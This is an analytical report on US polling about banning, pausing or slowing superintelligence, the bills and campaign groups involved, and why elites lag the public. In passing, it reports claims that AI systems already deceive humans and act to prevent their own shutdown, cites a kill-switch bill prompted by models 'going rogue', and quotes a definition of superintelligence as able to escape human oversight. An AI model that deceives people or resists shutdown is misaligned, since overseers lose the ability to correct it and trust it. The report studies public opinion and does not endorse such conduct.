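# Public support and elite resistance to prohibiting superintelligence

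## What does it mean to prohibit superintelligence, and who is asking for it?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds human cognitive ability across most fields. Nobody has built it, though several leading AI companies say they intend to. A prohibition would make it illegal to develop superintelligence, either permanently or until certain conditions are met. By September 2026, there were bills to do this in both the United States and Britain, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

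Polls find a lot of public support for stopping or slowing the development of superintelligence. Far fewer of the people who could bring about a ban have backed one, whether they are decision-makers (legislators, their staff, ministers and senior officials) or technology elites (the AI industry's executives, investors and leading researchers). This gap is hard to measure, partly because people who want to "stop superintelligence" can want quite different things.

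### What counts as superintelligence

Even the main campaign for a ban has used more than one definition. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American think tank, launched a public call for a ban in October 2025. Its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". The preamble to the call, FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, uses "essentially all cognitive tasks" instead. An AI system that outperformed every human at 70% of cognitive tasks would meet only the press release's definition.

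Other definitions are based on danger. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, written by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, uses both kinds. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, and also AI that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, defines superintelligence only by danger. California Insider reported that he described it as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A group of very good hacking agents might fit that description even if they were mediocre at most other things. A regulator using this definition would also have to judge what a system could do, not only how well it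 scores on exams.

Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that in the autumn of 2026 Donald Trump decided AI had a branding problem and renamed the whole technology "Super Intelligence". Anyone who learned the word from him could reasonably take "ban superintelligence" to mean "ban AI".

### From safety rules to a permanent ban

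The main proposals, from mildest to strictest, are these:

1. Safety rules let development go on at whatever speed companies choose, provided that they meet certain requirements. In July 2026 the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the federal government order the shutdown of a dangerous system. Moran said at the time that AI is going to keep advancing "and it should", according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026).
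2. A slowdown means continued development at a deliberately reduced pace. Team Human, a campaign fronted by online video creators, asks for "a global slowdown through international agreements" in Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, has undertaken to deliver the signatures to lawmakers. Industry leaders prefer the word "pacing". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written two essays under the title *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *AI #197*, reports that in part two Amodei set out five things that AI legislation needs to include.
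3. A pause is a temporary halt to developing AI above some level of capability or computing power. FLI asked for one in March 2023, of at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, among them Elon Musk, who then founded an AI company of his own, as TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* notes.
4. A conditional ban forbids superintelligence until stated conditions hold. FLI's 2025 statement is the standard example.
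5. A permanent ban has no such exit. Sanders and Casar want one, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. When you are racing towards a cliff, Sanders said, "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal".

A person can favour one of these and reject another. Tom's Hardware reported that when the Arizona congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI in November 2026, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI-powered medical research might save his life. Someone in his position could support a safety rule requiring companies to test every new model before release, but oppose a pause because it would delay the research he is waiting for. He could also support a ban on superintelligence that still allowed medical AI.

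So a group can support the strictest measure without supporting the milder ones. ControlAI wants a worldwide prohibition but says it does not support moratoriums on AI data centres, because they do not deal with the risk of extinction. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti also dismisses slowing AI development, arguing that it does nothing about the eventual threat. His group's draft American bill would forbid superintelligence while letting other AI development continue.

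A ban can be strict without being broad. A ban on superintelligence could be permanent but apply, on paper, only to something that does not exist, whereas a pause would temporarily stop a lot of fairly ordinary AI work.

A rule against building superintelligence has to be enforced before one is running, so these bills also target the steps that lead there. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would "monitor and restrict the precursors" of superintelligent AI, and the Sanders and Casar bill would restrict systems that could help to create it. The ban is much broader than its name suggests if the leading companies' next models count as precursors, but it may come too late to do anything if they don't. Its breadth will therefore depend largely on what legislators count as a precursor, and few people who answer a poll question on superintelligence can have that in mind.

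### The Statement on Superintelligence

FLI released its 30-word statement on 22 October 2025 (Semafor, *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”*, 2025). The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and only with "strong public buy-in".

Both conditions are vague. Nobody has the job of deciding when scientists agree, and on AI they disagree a good deal. Public buy-in could mean a referendum, a run of favourable polls or a vote in a legislature. Until both conditions are met, a conditional ban has the same effect as a permanent one. The vagueness probably helped to gather signatures, since a researcher who expects to solve the safety problem within ten years and a preacher who thinks nobody should ever build such a machine can both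 sign. The public is divided in the same way. In the poll that FLI released with the statement, 30% of US adults said superintelligence should never be built and 34% said it should be built only once it is safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

The signatories disagreed about whether they were asking for a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only required adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said in the same press release that experts "want to ban it". Advocates could use either description of the 30-word statement, depending on their audience. By the definitions above, Tegmark is right, because a legal prohibition that lifts only under certain conditions is still a prohibition.

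The statement made news because of the range of people who signed it. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who share computer science's top prize for the methods behind modern AI. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed alongside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under presidents of both parties. Other signatories included Prince Harry and Meghan, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, FLI recruited Bannon and Beck to try to appeal to Trump's movement.

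The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. That seems fair, though the Center campaigns on the same side. But Rice, Mullen and Bannon had all left government by the time they signed, and the only sitting politicians Castanet mentions were several British and European parliamentarians.

The Center for AI Safety counted over 50,000 signatures early on. A later tally was 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Some time after late March 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave a total of 134,015 in its list of open letters, more than four times the number for the 2023 pause letter. FLI verifies email addresses and filters out duplicates, so most signatories are presumably real people. But they went looking for a petition to sign, so their number is very little evidence of what everyone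 else thinks.

### The organisations behind the campaign

Four organisations do much of the campaigning for a ban or a pause, and their demands differ more than their shared cause might suggest.

FLI, founded in 2014, has made the widest range of requests. It asked for a pause in 2023 and a conditional ban in 2025. In March 2026 it helped coordinate *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose 34 principles range from labels on AI-generated content to criminal liability for executives. The declaration repeats the 2025 statement's two conditions on superintelligence, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration*. FLI has also paid for an $8 million advertising campaign aimed at voters in five states.

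FLI's more recent requests have been milder, or at least narrower. In September 2026, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026) targeted one practice, using AI systems to build better ones. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, Kleinman (2026) claimed the result for FLI's side in *The pro-human movement is winning* and wrote that voters want "strong and effective guardrails now", meaning safety rules. The winning candidates he praised had run on regulating AI, and he did not credit them with supporting a ban, so their victories can't simply be counted as votes for prohibition.

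ControlAI is the most focused of the four on prohibition. It says that since mid-2025 it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff on the need for a global ban, though those briefed did not necessarily endorse one, and that it has helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to their representatives. In Britain it drafted the bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026 as a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that such bills very rarely become law. But in Britain, too, ControlAI has asked for less than a ban when it wanted many supporters. More than 100 British lawmakers have backed its campaign statement, which calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Miotti called for prohibition separately, in his own comments.

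PauseAI, a volunteer protest movement, wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and under democratic control. In practice, this pause is close to a conditional ban but covers more systems. PauseAI, ControlAI and FLI have all endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research nonprofit in California, wants governments to agree on an international halt to work towards superintelligence. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries which break limits on computing power should face air strikes on their data centres, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading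 AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

The same people often support measures at several points on the scale. Hinton and Bengio signed the call for a ban in 2025, and in October 2026 they joined about 400 scientists who asked for containment standards and an international oversight body, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight*. These positions are consistent, since someone can want a rule today and a ban as soon as possible. But when an official turns such a person away, it is hard to tell whether the official is rejecting the ban, the milder rule or the person.

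### Salience, elite cues and partisan coding

Salience helps explain the gap. In the study of public opinion, it means how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues, especially when voting. A woman may sincerely tell a pollster that she wants superintelligence banned, then choose her senator based on the price of groceries. The senator can ignore her opinion on AI without losing her vote.

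An elite cue is a signal from a party leader or other trusted figure that tells supporters what to think. Cues probably matter more on unfamiliar subjects, and few subjects are less familiar than a machine that nobody has built. Bannon's signature told Trump's supporters that a ban was something people like them could want. A week earlier they had received the opposite cue from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" about AI risks, as Transformer reported. (FLI gives money to Transformer's publisher, which Transformer disclosed.)

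Partisan coding happens when people come to see a policy as belonging to one party and the other party's supporters reject it as a result, sometimes without looking at its content. Opponents of a policy can try to cause this. In *AI #189* (October 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz accused critics of AI safety of attacking the people associated with it in order to create "negative polarization", which is dislike of an idea because of who holds it. Mowshowitz is on the side under attack, and his accusation about the critics' motives is not evidence that the tactic works.

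One common worry about campaigning for a ban is that it alienates decision-makers more than voters. A voter who finds the demand extreme can ignore it, but an official may stop meeting with the group, which then also loses the chance to argue for safety rules. Because this claim compares officials with voters, polls of the public can't settle it alone, however lopsided they are. Testing it also requires evidence on how officials treat people who ask for a ban and people who ask for less.

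The other worry is that demanding a ban will lead people to associate the idea with one party. In October 2025, Bannon and Rice both signed the demand. Eleven months later, Sanders, an independent on the left, and Casar, a Democrat, introduced the bill to enact it. The day after the midterms, Ansari wrote that a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence should be at the "top of the Democratic agenda".

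## What do polls find when they ask about bans, pauses and slowdowns?

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, and most want the government to set safety rules for it. Whether a majority also wants a pause or a ban depends on how pollsters word the question and which answers they offer. In September 2026, 68% of voters in one poll supported a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. In another poll that month, only 30% of adults chose a pause when a slowdown was also an option.

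Public support for slowing AI down predates the campaign for a ban. In 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that polls on advanced AI. According to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote at the time that the results seemed to show "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion". Earlier that year, in April, the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 adults about pausing some AI research and about regulating AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Pollsters have asked versions of both questions ever since.

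### Polls on banning superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid for the most detailed poll on the subject. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults online in the weeks before FLI launched its call for a prohibition. Of those surveyed, 30% would never allow superintelligence and 34% would allow it only once it is safe. FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) combines these groups to report 64% support for at least a conditional ban on what the pollster called "superhuman AI".

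FLI also reports in its headline findings that only 5% support the "status quo of fast, unregulated development". That figure counts only people who want AI companies to go "as quickly as possible". The pollster's own report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), puts 16% of adults in favour of continuing to develop superhuman AI under current conditions, because it also counts those who would leave the matter to normal business processes. Companies already develop AI through normal business processes, so 16% seems a fairer estimate of support for the status quo, though it is still a small minority.

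Respondents first read that superhuman AI would far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. They also read that many researchers think AI could go from expert level to superhuman within months or even weeks. They then rated reasons for and against building it. The list was reasonably balanced, with 67% saying that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to build superhuman AI and 66% saying that the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to. But having just thought about extinction may have affected their later answers.

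Oddly, about 23% said that human extinction was a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. A few may believe this, but many probably misread a confusing question and meant that extinction would be bad.

Respondents could also support several approaches. 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, so at least 37% supported both. Some of them may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards. Among the respondents who knew least about what AI can do, heavy regulation and an immediate pause were the two most popular approaches, yet 39% also supported unrestricted development, which is harder to explain. Some people agree with almost anything a pollster proposes, and a poll that only asks whether they support a ban will count them as supporters.

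Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, conducted the other poll on a ban. In September 2026, it asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% would support the bill and 25% would oppose it.

This question asked for a single answer on two policies. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has established safety rules, in addition to the permanent ban. A voter who liked the pause but was unsure about a permanent ban had to accept both or reject both, so we can't tell from the 68% how many people support either policy on its own.

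### Polls on pauses and slowdowns

The survey company Verasight asked a cleaner question in the summer of 2025. According to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67% of adults favoured a temporary halt to work on AI that can beat people at most tasks until regulation is stronger, while 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure. Such an AI is more or less a superintelligence, so this pause is close to a conditional ban on superintelligence, though stronger regulation is a much easier condition to meet than FLI's. Verasight did begin the question by saying that "some experts" had proposed the idea, which is a mild elite cue.

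Support was lower in a poll that Politico commissioned from Public First, a London research firm. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 48% of adults wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. As Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) paraphrases the options, respondents who chose a pause were also agreeing that AI is already advanced enough, while those who chose to continue were agreeing that more powerful models would bring humanity significant benefits.

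Polls find very little opposition to slowing AI development. In a September 2026 Reuters and Ipsos poll, 55% of respondents thought a slowdown would be a good thing and 13% thought it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The rest were unsure or gave no answer. A CBS News and YouGov poll from the same week found that Americans wanted AI development to slow down but that very few wanted to stop it completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

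Polls also often ask whether AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults thought so in a late September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. Seven months earlier the figure was 63%, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The two polls offered slightly different answers. In Pew's poll, 16% said they were not sure, whereas AP-NORC's three answers about speed add up to 99%. But people who might have said "not sure" seem to have mostly chosen "about right" or "too slow" in the AP-NORC poll. The share saying "too fast" hardly changed, despite a summer of alarming news about AI.

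Some pollsters get lower numbers. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast.

People can say that AI is moving too fast without supporting any particular policy. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. A ban on superintelligence might do nothing about self-driving trucks, and it might not do much about data centres, which the article says have become an issue in major political races. So it would be a mistake to count all of the 64% as supporters of a ban, or even of a pause.

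Some pollsters make people choose between safety and speed, with nothing in between. Around three-quarters or more choose safety:

- The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 77% in the Axios Harris poll wanted companies to get AI right even if progress is slower, and 23% wanted rapid progress despite mistakes.
- In December 2025, about 80% of registered voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, while 20% preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.
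- In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% thought it was more important for the United States to stay ahead.

We learn little about support for bans from these questions because they are so easy to agree with. An AI executive who opposed every proposal in this section could sincerely say that AI companies should be careful.

### Polls on safety rules

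Support is highest for safety rules. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of adults support independent safety standards for AI companies, even though respondents were told that the standards might slow AI development (elbalad.news, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*). In the same poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to put safeguards on AI, and 69% thought it important to keep competing with China. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September 2026 (최, *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*).

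Gallup found much the same a year earlier, in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) says that 97% of adults agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, 80% wanted the government to keep such rules even if AI develops more slowly as a result, and 72% wanted independent experts to test AI products. The question behind the 97% figure didn't say how strict the rules should be, so people who only want AI companies to publish an annual safety report would agree with it, as would people who want to shut all those companies down.

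Support falls when pollsters ask about stricter measures or offer a real alternative. Even so, Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% want strict regulation because of AI's risks, more than twice the 25% who want minimal regulation to promote innovation.

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute had 1,007 likely voters choose between pairs of policies. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative offered, and that having no regulation always lost. Pollsters should use this method more often, because legislators usually choose among several proposals, and a poll that asks about each one separately can find majorities for all of them without showing which one people want most. The institute also found that 86% want a guaranteed off switch for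 the most powerful systems.

Most Americans think the government has done too little about AI. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) put the share at 65% in a survey in February and March. Quinnipiac put it at 74% in March, up from 69% the year before, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. In May, 77% of voters told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation, according to Balara's (2026) *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*.

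### The main polls compared

All of these polls took place before the November 2026 midterms. The questions are in paraphrase.

| Pollster and sponsor | Dates and sample | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 Sept 2026; 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Labow; Los Angeles Times |
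| Quinnipiac | 24–27 Sept 2026; 1,202 adults | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | 86% yes | Quinnipiac University Poll; 최 |
| Quinnipiac | Same poll | Should development of powerful AI pause, slow down, stay at its current pace or speed up? | 30% pause, 47% slow down, 14% current pace, 5% speed up | elbalad.news |
| Ipsos for Reuters | Four days to 20 Sept 2026; 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad | The Straits Times |
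| YouGov for CBS News | 16–18 Sept 2026; 2,051 adults | What should happen to the pace of AI development? | Slow down; very few for stopping completely | CBS News |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 Sept 2026; 2,064 adults | Is AI advanced enough that we should pause, or should we continue for the benefits? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know | Blaze Media |
| Data for Progress | Published Sept 2026; over 1,300 likely voters | Do you support pausing advanced AI temporarily and banning superintelligence permanently? | 68% support, 25% oppose | Common Dreams |
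| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Which of two policies on advanced AI do you prefer? | Mandatory standards beat every alternative | AI Policy Institute |
| Pew | 17–23 Feb 2026; US adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure | Pew Research Center |
| Bryson Gillette for FLI | 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025; 2,000 adults | How, if at all, should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% never or not until proven safe (30% never); 5% as quickly as possible | Future of Life Institute; Bryson Gillette |
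| Gallup with SCSP | Published Sept 2025; US adults | Should the government keep AI safety rules even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes | Public Citizen |
| Verasight | 30 July–4 Aug 2025; 1,509 adults | Do you support pausing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until there are stronger regulations? | 67% support, 16% oppose, 17% not sure | Verasight |

### A bill, a pause and a choice of speeds

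Three of the September 2026 polls seem to contradict each other. Data for Progress found 68% support for a bill that includes a pause, Public First found 48% support for a pause, and Quinnipiac found 30%. The margins of error, 2.2 points for Public First and 3.5 for Quinnipiac, are too small for chance to explain these differences.

The answer options probably explain most of the difference between the polls' results. Quinnipiac let people choose a slowdown, and 47% did. Public First offered no slowdown, so people who wanted one had to choose between pausing, continuing and saying they didn't know. Data for Progress asked only whether people supported the bill. Someone who wants a slowdown may well support a bill that goes further than they want if the alternative seems to be doing nothing.

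Suppose, for example, that the same 100 people answered all three questions. On Quinnipiac's, 30 choose a pause, 47 choose a slowdown, 19 want the current pace or faster, and 4 give no answer.

If the same people were asked Public First's question, the 30 would choose the pause again and the 19 would choose to continue. To match the real result, 18 of the 47 who wanted a slowdown would have to choose the pause, 12 would have to choose to continue, and 17 would have to say they don't know. That seems a natural split when people's favourite option is missing.

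If the same people are then asked about the bill, the 30 support it and the 19 oppose it. To match the 68 in favour and 25 against that Data for Progress found, 38 of the 47 would this time have to support it, 6 oppose it and 3 be undecided. Nobody would have to change their mind about how fast AI should develop.

Real opinions don't divide this neatly, and Data for Progress polled likely voters, while the other two polls surveyed all adults. But the example shows that a single public whose largest group wants a slowdown could give all three results.

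The "don't know" option also affects the results. Excluding respondents who didn't choose a side raises support from 48% to 61% in Public First's poll and from 68% to 73% in the Data for Progress poll, which narrows the gap from 20 points to 12. So undecided respondents account for roughly 8 of the 20 points, assuming they would have split like everyone else if pressed.

The conditions may explain some of the remaining 12 points. The bill's pause would end once a regulator has set safety rules. Public First's pause had no stated end, and choosing it meant agreeing that AI is already advanced enough. A person hoping for AI-powered medical research could accept the bill's pause but reject Public First's. Conditions can't explain Quinnipiac's low figure, however. Its pause would last only until the safety of AI systems could be assessed, which should have made it more attractive than Public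 First's, but it got 18 points less support. The option to slow down seems to have mattered more than the condition.

News coverage probably doesn't explain the difference. Data for Progress published its result first, a day after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. Quinnipiac polled last, after more than two weeks of coverage of such warnings, and found less support for a pause. If the coverage had pushed people towards stricter measures, Quinnipiac should have found more support.

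### Do advocates' polls find more support?

Readers may reasonably be suspicious of a poll on banning superintelligence when its funder wants a ban. One way to check is to compare advocates' polls with independent ones on similar questions. I count FLI, the AI Policy Institute, Data for Progress and the campaign group Demand Progress as advocates here, although the AI Policy Institute describes its research as independent. Gallup's survey is a mixed case because SCSP's interest in beating China would, if anything, favour faster development.

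The closest match between polls is on a conditional pause. FLI, an advocacy group, found 64% support for a pause until AI is proven safe, and Verasight found 67% support for a pause until stronger regulations are in place. FLI's figure is slightly lower, perhaps because proof of safety is harder to get than regulation.

Advocates' polls also found less support for safety rules that slow AI down. Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans* reports that 57% of voters want more government oversight of AI companies even if progress is slower. On similar questions, Gallup found 80% support and Quinnipiac found 86%. The comparison is a bit unfair to Demand Progress, because more oversight is a stronger demand than keeping safety rules.

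Advocates got higher numbers on other questions. In FLI's survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, compared with 59% who wanted strict regulation in the Rutgers survey. But Rutgers made people choose between strict and minimal regulation, while FLI let them support as many approaches as they liked. In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, 72% wanted to slow AI down. That is far more than the 55% who told Reuters and Ipsos that a slowdown would be good, but less than the 77% who chose either a slowdown or a pause in Quinnipiac's poll.

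So advocates' figures aren't consistently higher than independent ones, and where they differ, the wording usually explains the difference better than the sponsor does. But this is based on a few imperfect comparisons between published polls, and advocacy groups could have withheld disappointing results.

The sponsor's influence is easier to see in what a poll asks and how the results are presented. FLI, for example, described 5% as support for the status quo. It also says that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. In its poll, 72% of those who scored highest on a knowledge test wanted superhuman AI banned at least until it is safe, against 49% of those who scored lowest. But respondents earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, and people who know those things are likely to be more worried about AI, whatever else they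 know about it.

A bigger problem is that the two polls that asked directly about banning superintelligence came from advocates. Independent pollsters have mostly asked about the speed of AI development and about safety rules. Verasight's question is the closest to an independent check, and its result supports FLI's. It would still help if an independent pollster offered people a permanent ban, a conditional ban, a slowdown and safety rules in the same question.

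### Which proposals have majority support?

A large majority supports safety rules in every poll that asks about them, including polls that mention slower progress as a downside. Most people also favor slower development, with 55% calling it a good thing and 77% choosing a slowdown or a pause when offered a choice of speeds.

A conditional pause has majority support when it is the only proposal offered, with 64% in FLI's poll and 67% in Verasight's. A conditional ban on superintelligence also has majority support if we count both the people who would never allow it and those who would allow it once it is safe. It makes sense to combine them because both groups would want a ban today.

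Only a plurality supports an open-ended pause, 48% to 31%. A slowdown is the first choice of 47%, also just short of a majority, because many of the others want to go further and pause.

When polls offer a slowdown as an option, a pause does not get even a plurality. Very few people support stopping AI completely or speeding it up.

Support for a permanent ban on superintelligence is the hardest to gauge. Only 30% chose it in FLI's poll, slightly fewer than the 34% who would allow superintelligence once it is safe. The 68% support for the Sanders and Casar bill is the best evidence that a majority would accept a permanent ban, but the bill also included a temporary pause and a new regulator, which those voters may have wanted more.

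## How firm is public support, and does it affect votes?

Polls show that most Americans would accept strict limits on AI, but answering a poll doesn't commit them to anything. Some might change their minds after hearing a good argument against a ban, and for many the issue might never affect their vote. The November 2026 midterms showed that AI can now matter in an election. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. It is much less clear that superintelligence mattered, because opponents of data centres mention the environment more often than AI itself.

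### Why a majority can be weak

People who answer a poll question about superintelligence may be thinking about it for the first time, with only a few seconds to decide. They say yes sincerely because the proposal sounds sensible, but they could say no a week later if the question were worded differently. In Politico's poll on a pause, 22% said they didn't know, and some of those who gave an opinion were probably unsure too.

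Some people agree with almost anything a pollster suggests, as some did in FLI's poll. Suppose that 50 people in 100 want to ban superintelligence, 30 want to allow it, and 20 have no view but agree with anything that sounds reasonable. If a pollster asks whether the government should ban it, 70 will say yes. If she asks whether the government should allow it, 50 will say yes, and the public will look evenly split. Pollsters can detect this by giving each version of the question to a random half of the sample.

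The problem casts some doubt on the 68% support for the Sanders and Casar bill. It matters less for the 64% in FLI's poll who wanted at least a conditional ban, because they picked from a list of answers and had no single proposal to agree with.

Respondents may also not have heard the downsides of a ban. FLI's pollster described benefits and risks together, so we can't tell how each affected people's answers. An experiment could measure how much a strong argument against a ban reduces support by showing it to a random half of the sample and comparing the two halves.

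### Does competition with China change people's minds?

An obvious argument against an American ban is that China might build superintelligence anyway. Polls that mention China suggest that competing with it outweighs safety for only a minority. When Reuters/Ipsos and Fox News asked people to choose between safety and staying ahead, fewer than a quarter chose staying ahead, but the questions didn't describe what falling behind would mean. In a Quinnipiac poll that let people call both important, 91% said safeguards were important and 69% said competing with China was, so at least 60% must have said both were.

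Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) examined the same tension in more detail in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. They surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 through a panel run by their employer, the research organisation RAND. On a ten-point scale, 72% gave at least a 6 to the importance of American leadership in AI, and 72% did so for their concern about China leading instead. Slightly more, 78%, gave at least a 6 to oversight of AI that rivals or exceeds human capability.

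The survey then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. Among those who chose one of the arrangements on offer, more than half picked a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business. People who want America to win might be expected to choose the US government or private companies instead.

People who worried more about China were somewhat more likely to choose the US government. Each extra point of worry raised the odds by about 14%, apparently compared with choosing "None of the above". But worrying about China had no clear effect on whether people chose a multinational partnership, so it doesn't seem to put people off international control of AI. That is mildly good news for ControlAI, PauseAI and MIRI, which all want an international agreement.

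"None of the above" was the most common answer. Sargent and colleagues treat it as having no opinion, which would mean that many people who want oversight haven't decided who should provide it. But some respondents may have chosen it because they trust nobody to run such systems, a view close to wanting a ban. The survey can't distinguish between these two groups.

None of these four polls included a question about whether people would support a ban on superintelligence if China refused to adopt one, and none of their published results compares people who heard this argument against a ban with people who didn't. Hearing it would probably reduce support, but perhaps not by much. The share of people who put staying ahead of China first in the Reuters/Ipsos poll (23%) is close to the share who opposed the Sanders and Casar bill (25%). If these are mostly the same sort of people, the voters who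 find the China argument most convincing already oppose a ban. A well-funded campaign could still persuade others to oppose one, especially those who have never thought about the question.

### From a minor concern to a midterm issue

A year before the midterms, few voters were thinking about AI when they voted. The Associated Press surveyed more than 17,000 voters in the November 2025 elections in New Jersey, Virginia, California and New York City. According to AP's *In Election 2025, the economy's still the main thing* (2025), about a third of New Jersey voters named taxes as the top issue, about a third named the economy and about two in ten named health care, leaving few who named anything else.

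AI did not look like a major campaign issue in February 2026 either. Navigator Research's *Navigator Update Battleground Toplines 02.23.2026* (2026) reports what voters in closely fought districts wanted Congress to prioritize. Its list of 15 issues omits AI but includes gun violence and foreign affairs, which hardly anyone chose. Voters couldn't choose AI, so its absence is better evidence of what the pollster expected to matter than of what voters cared about.

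The change is clearer in the number of local votes on data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI systems. In April 2026, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed five for the year. By 13 November, voters had decided 47.

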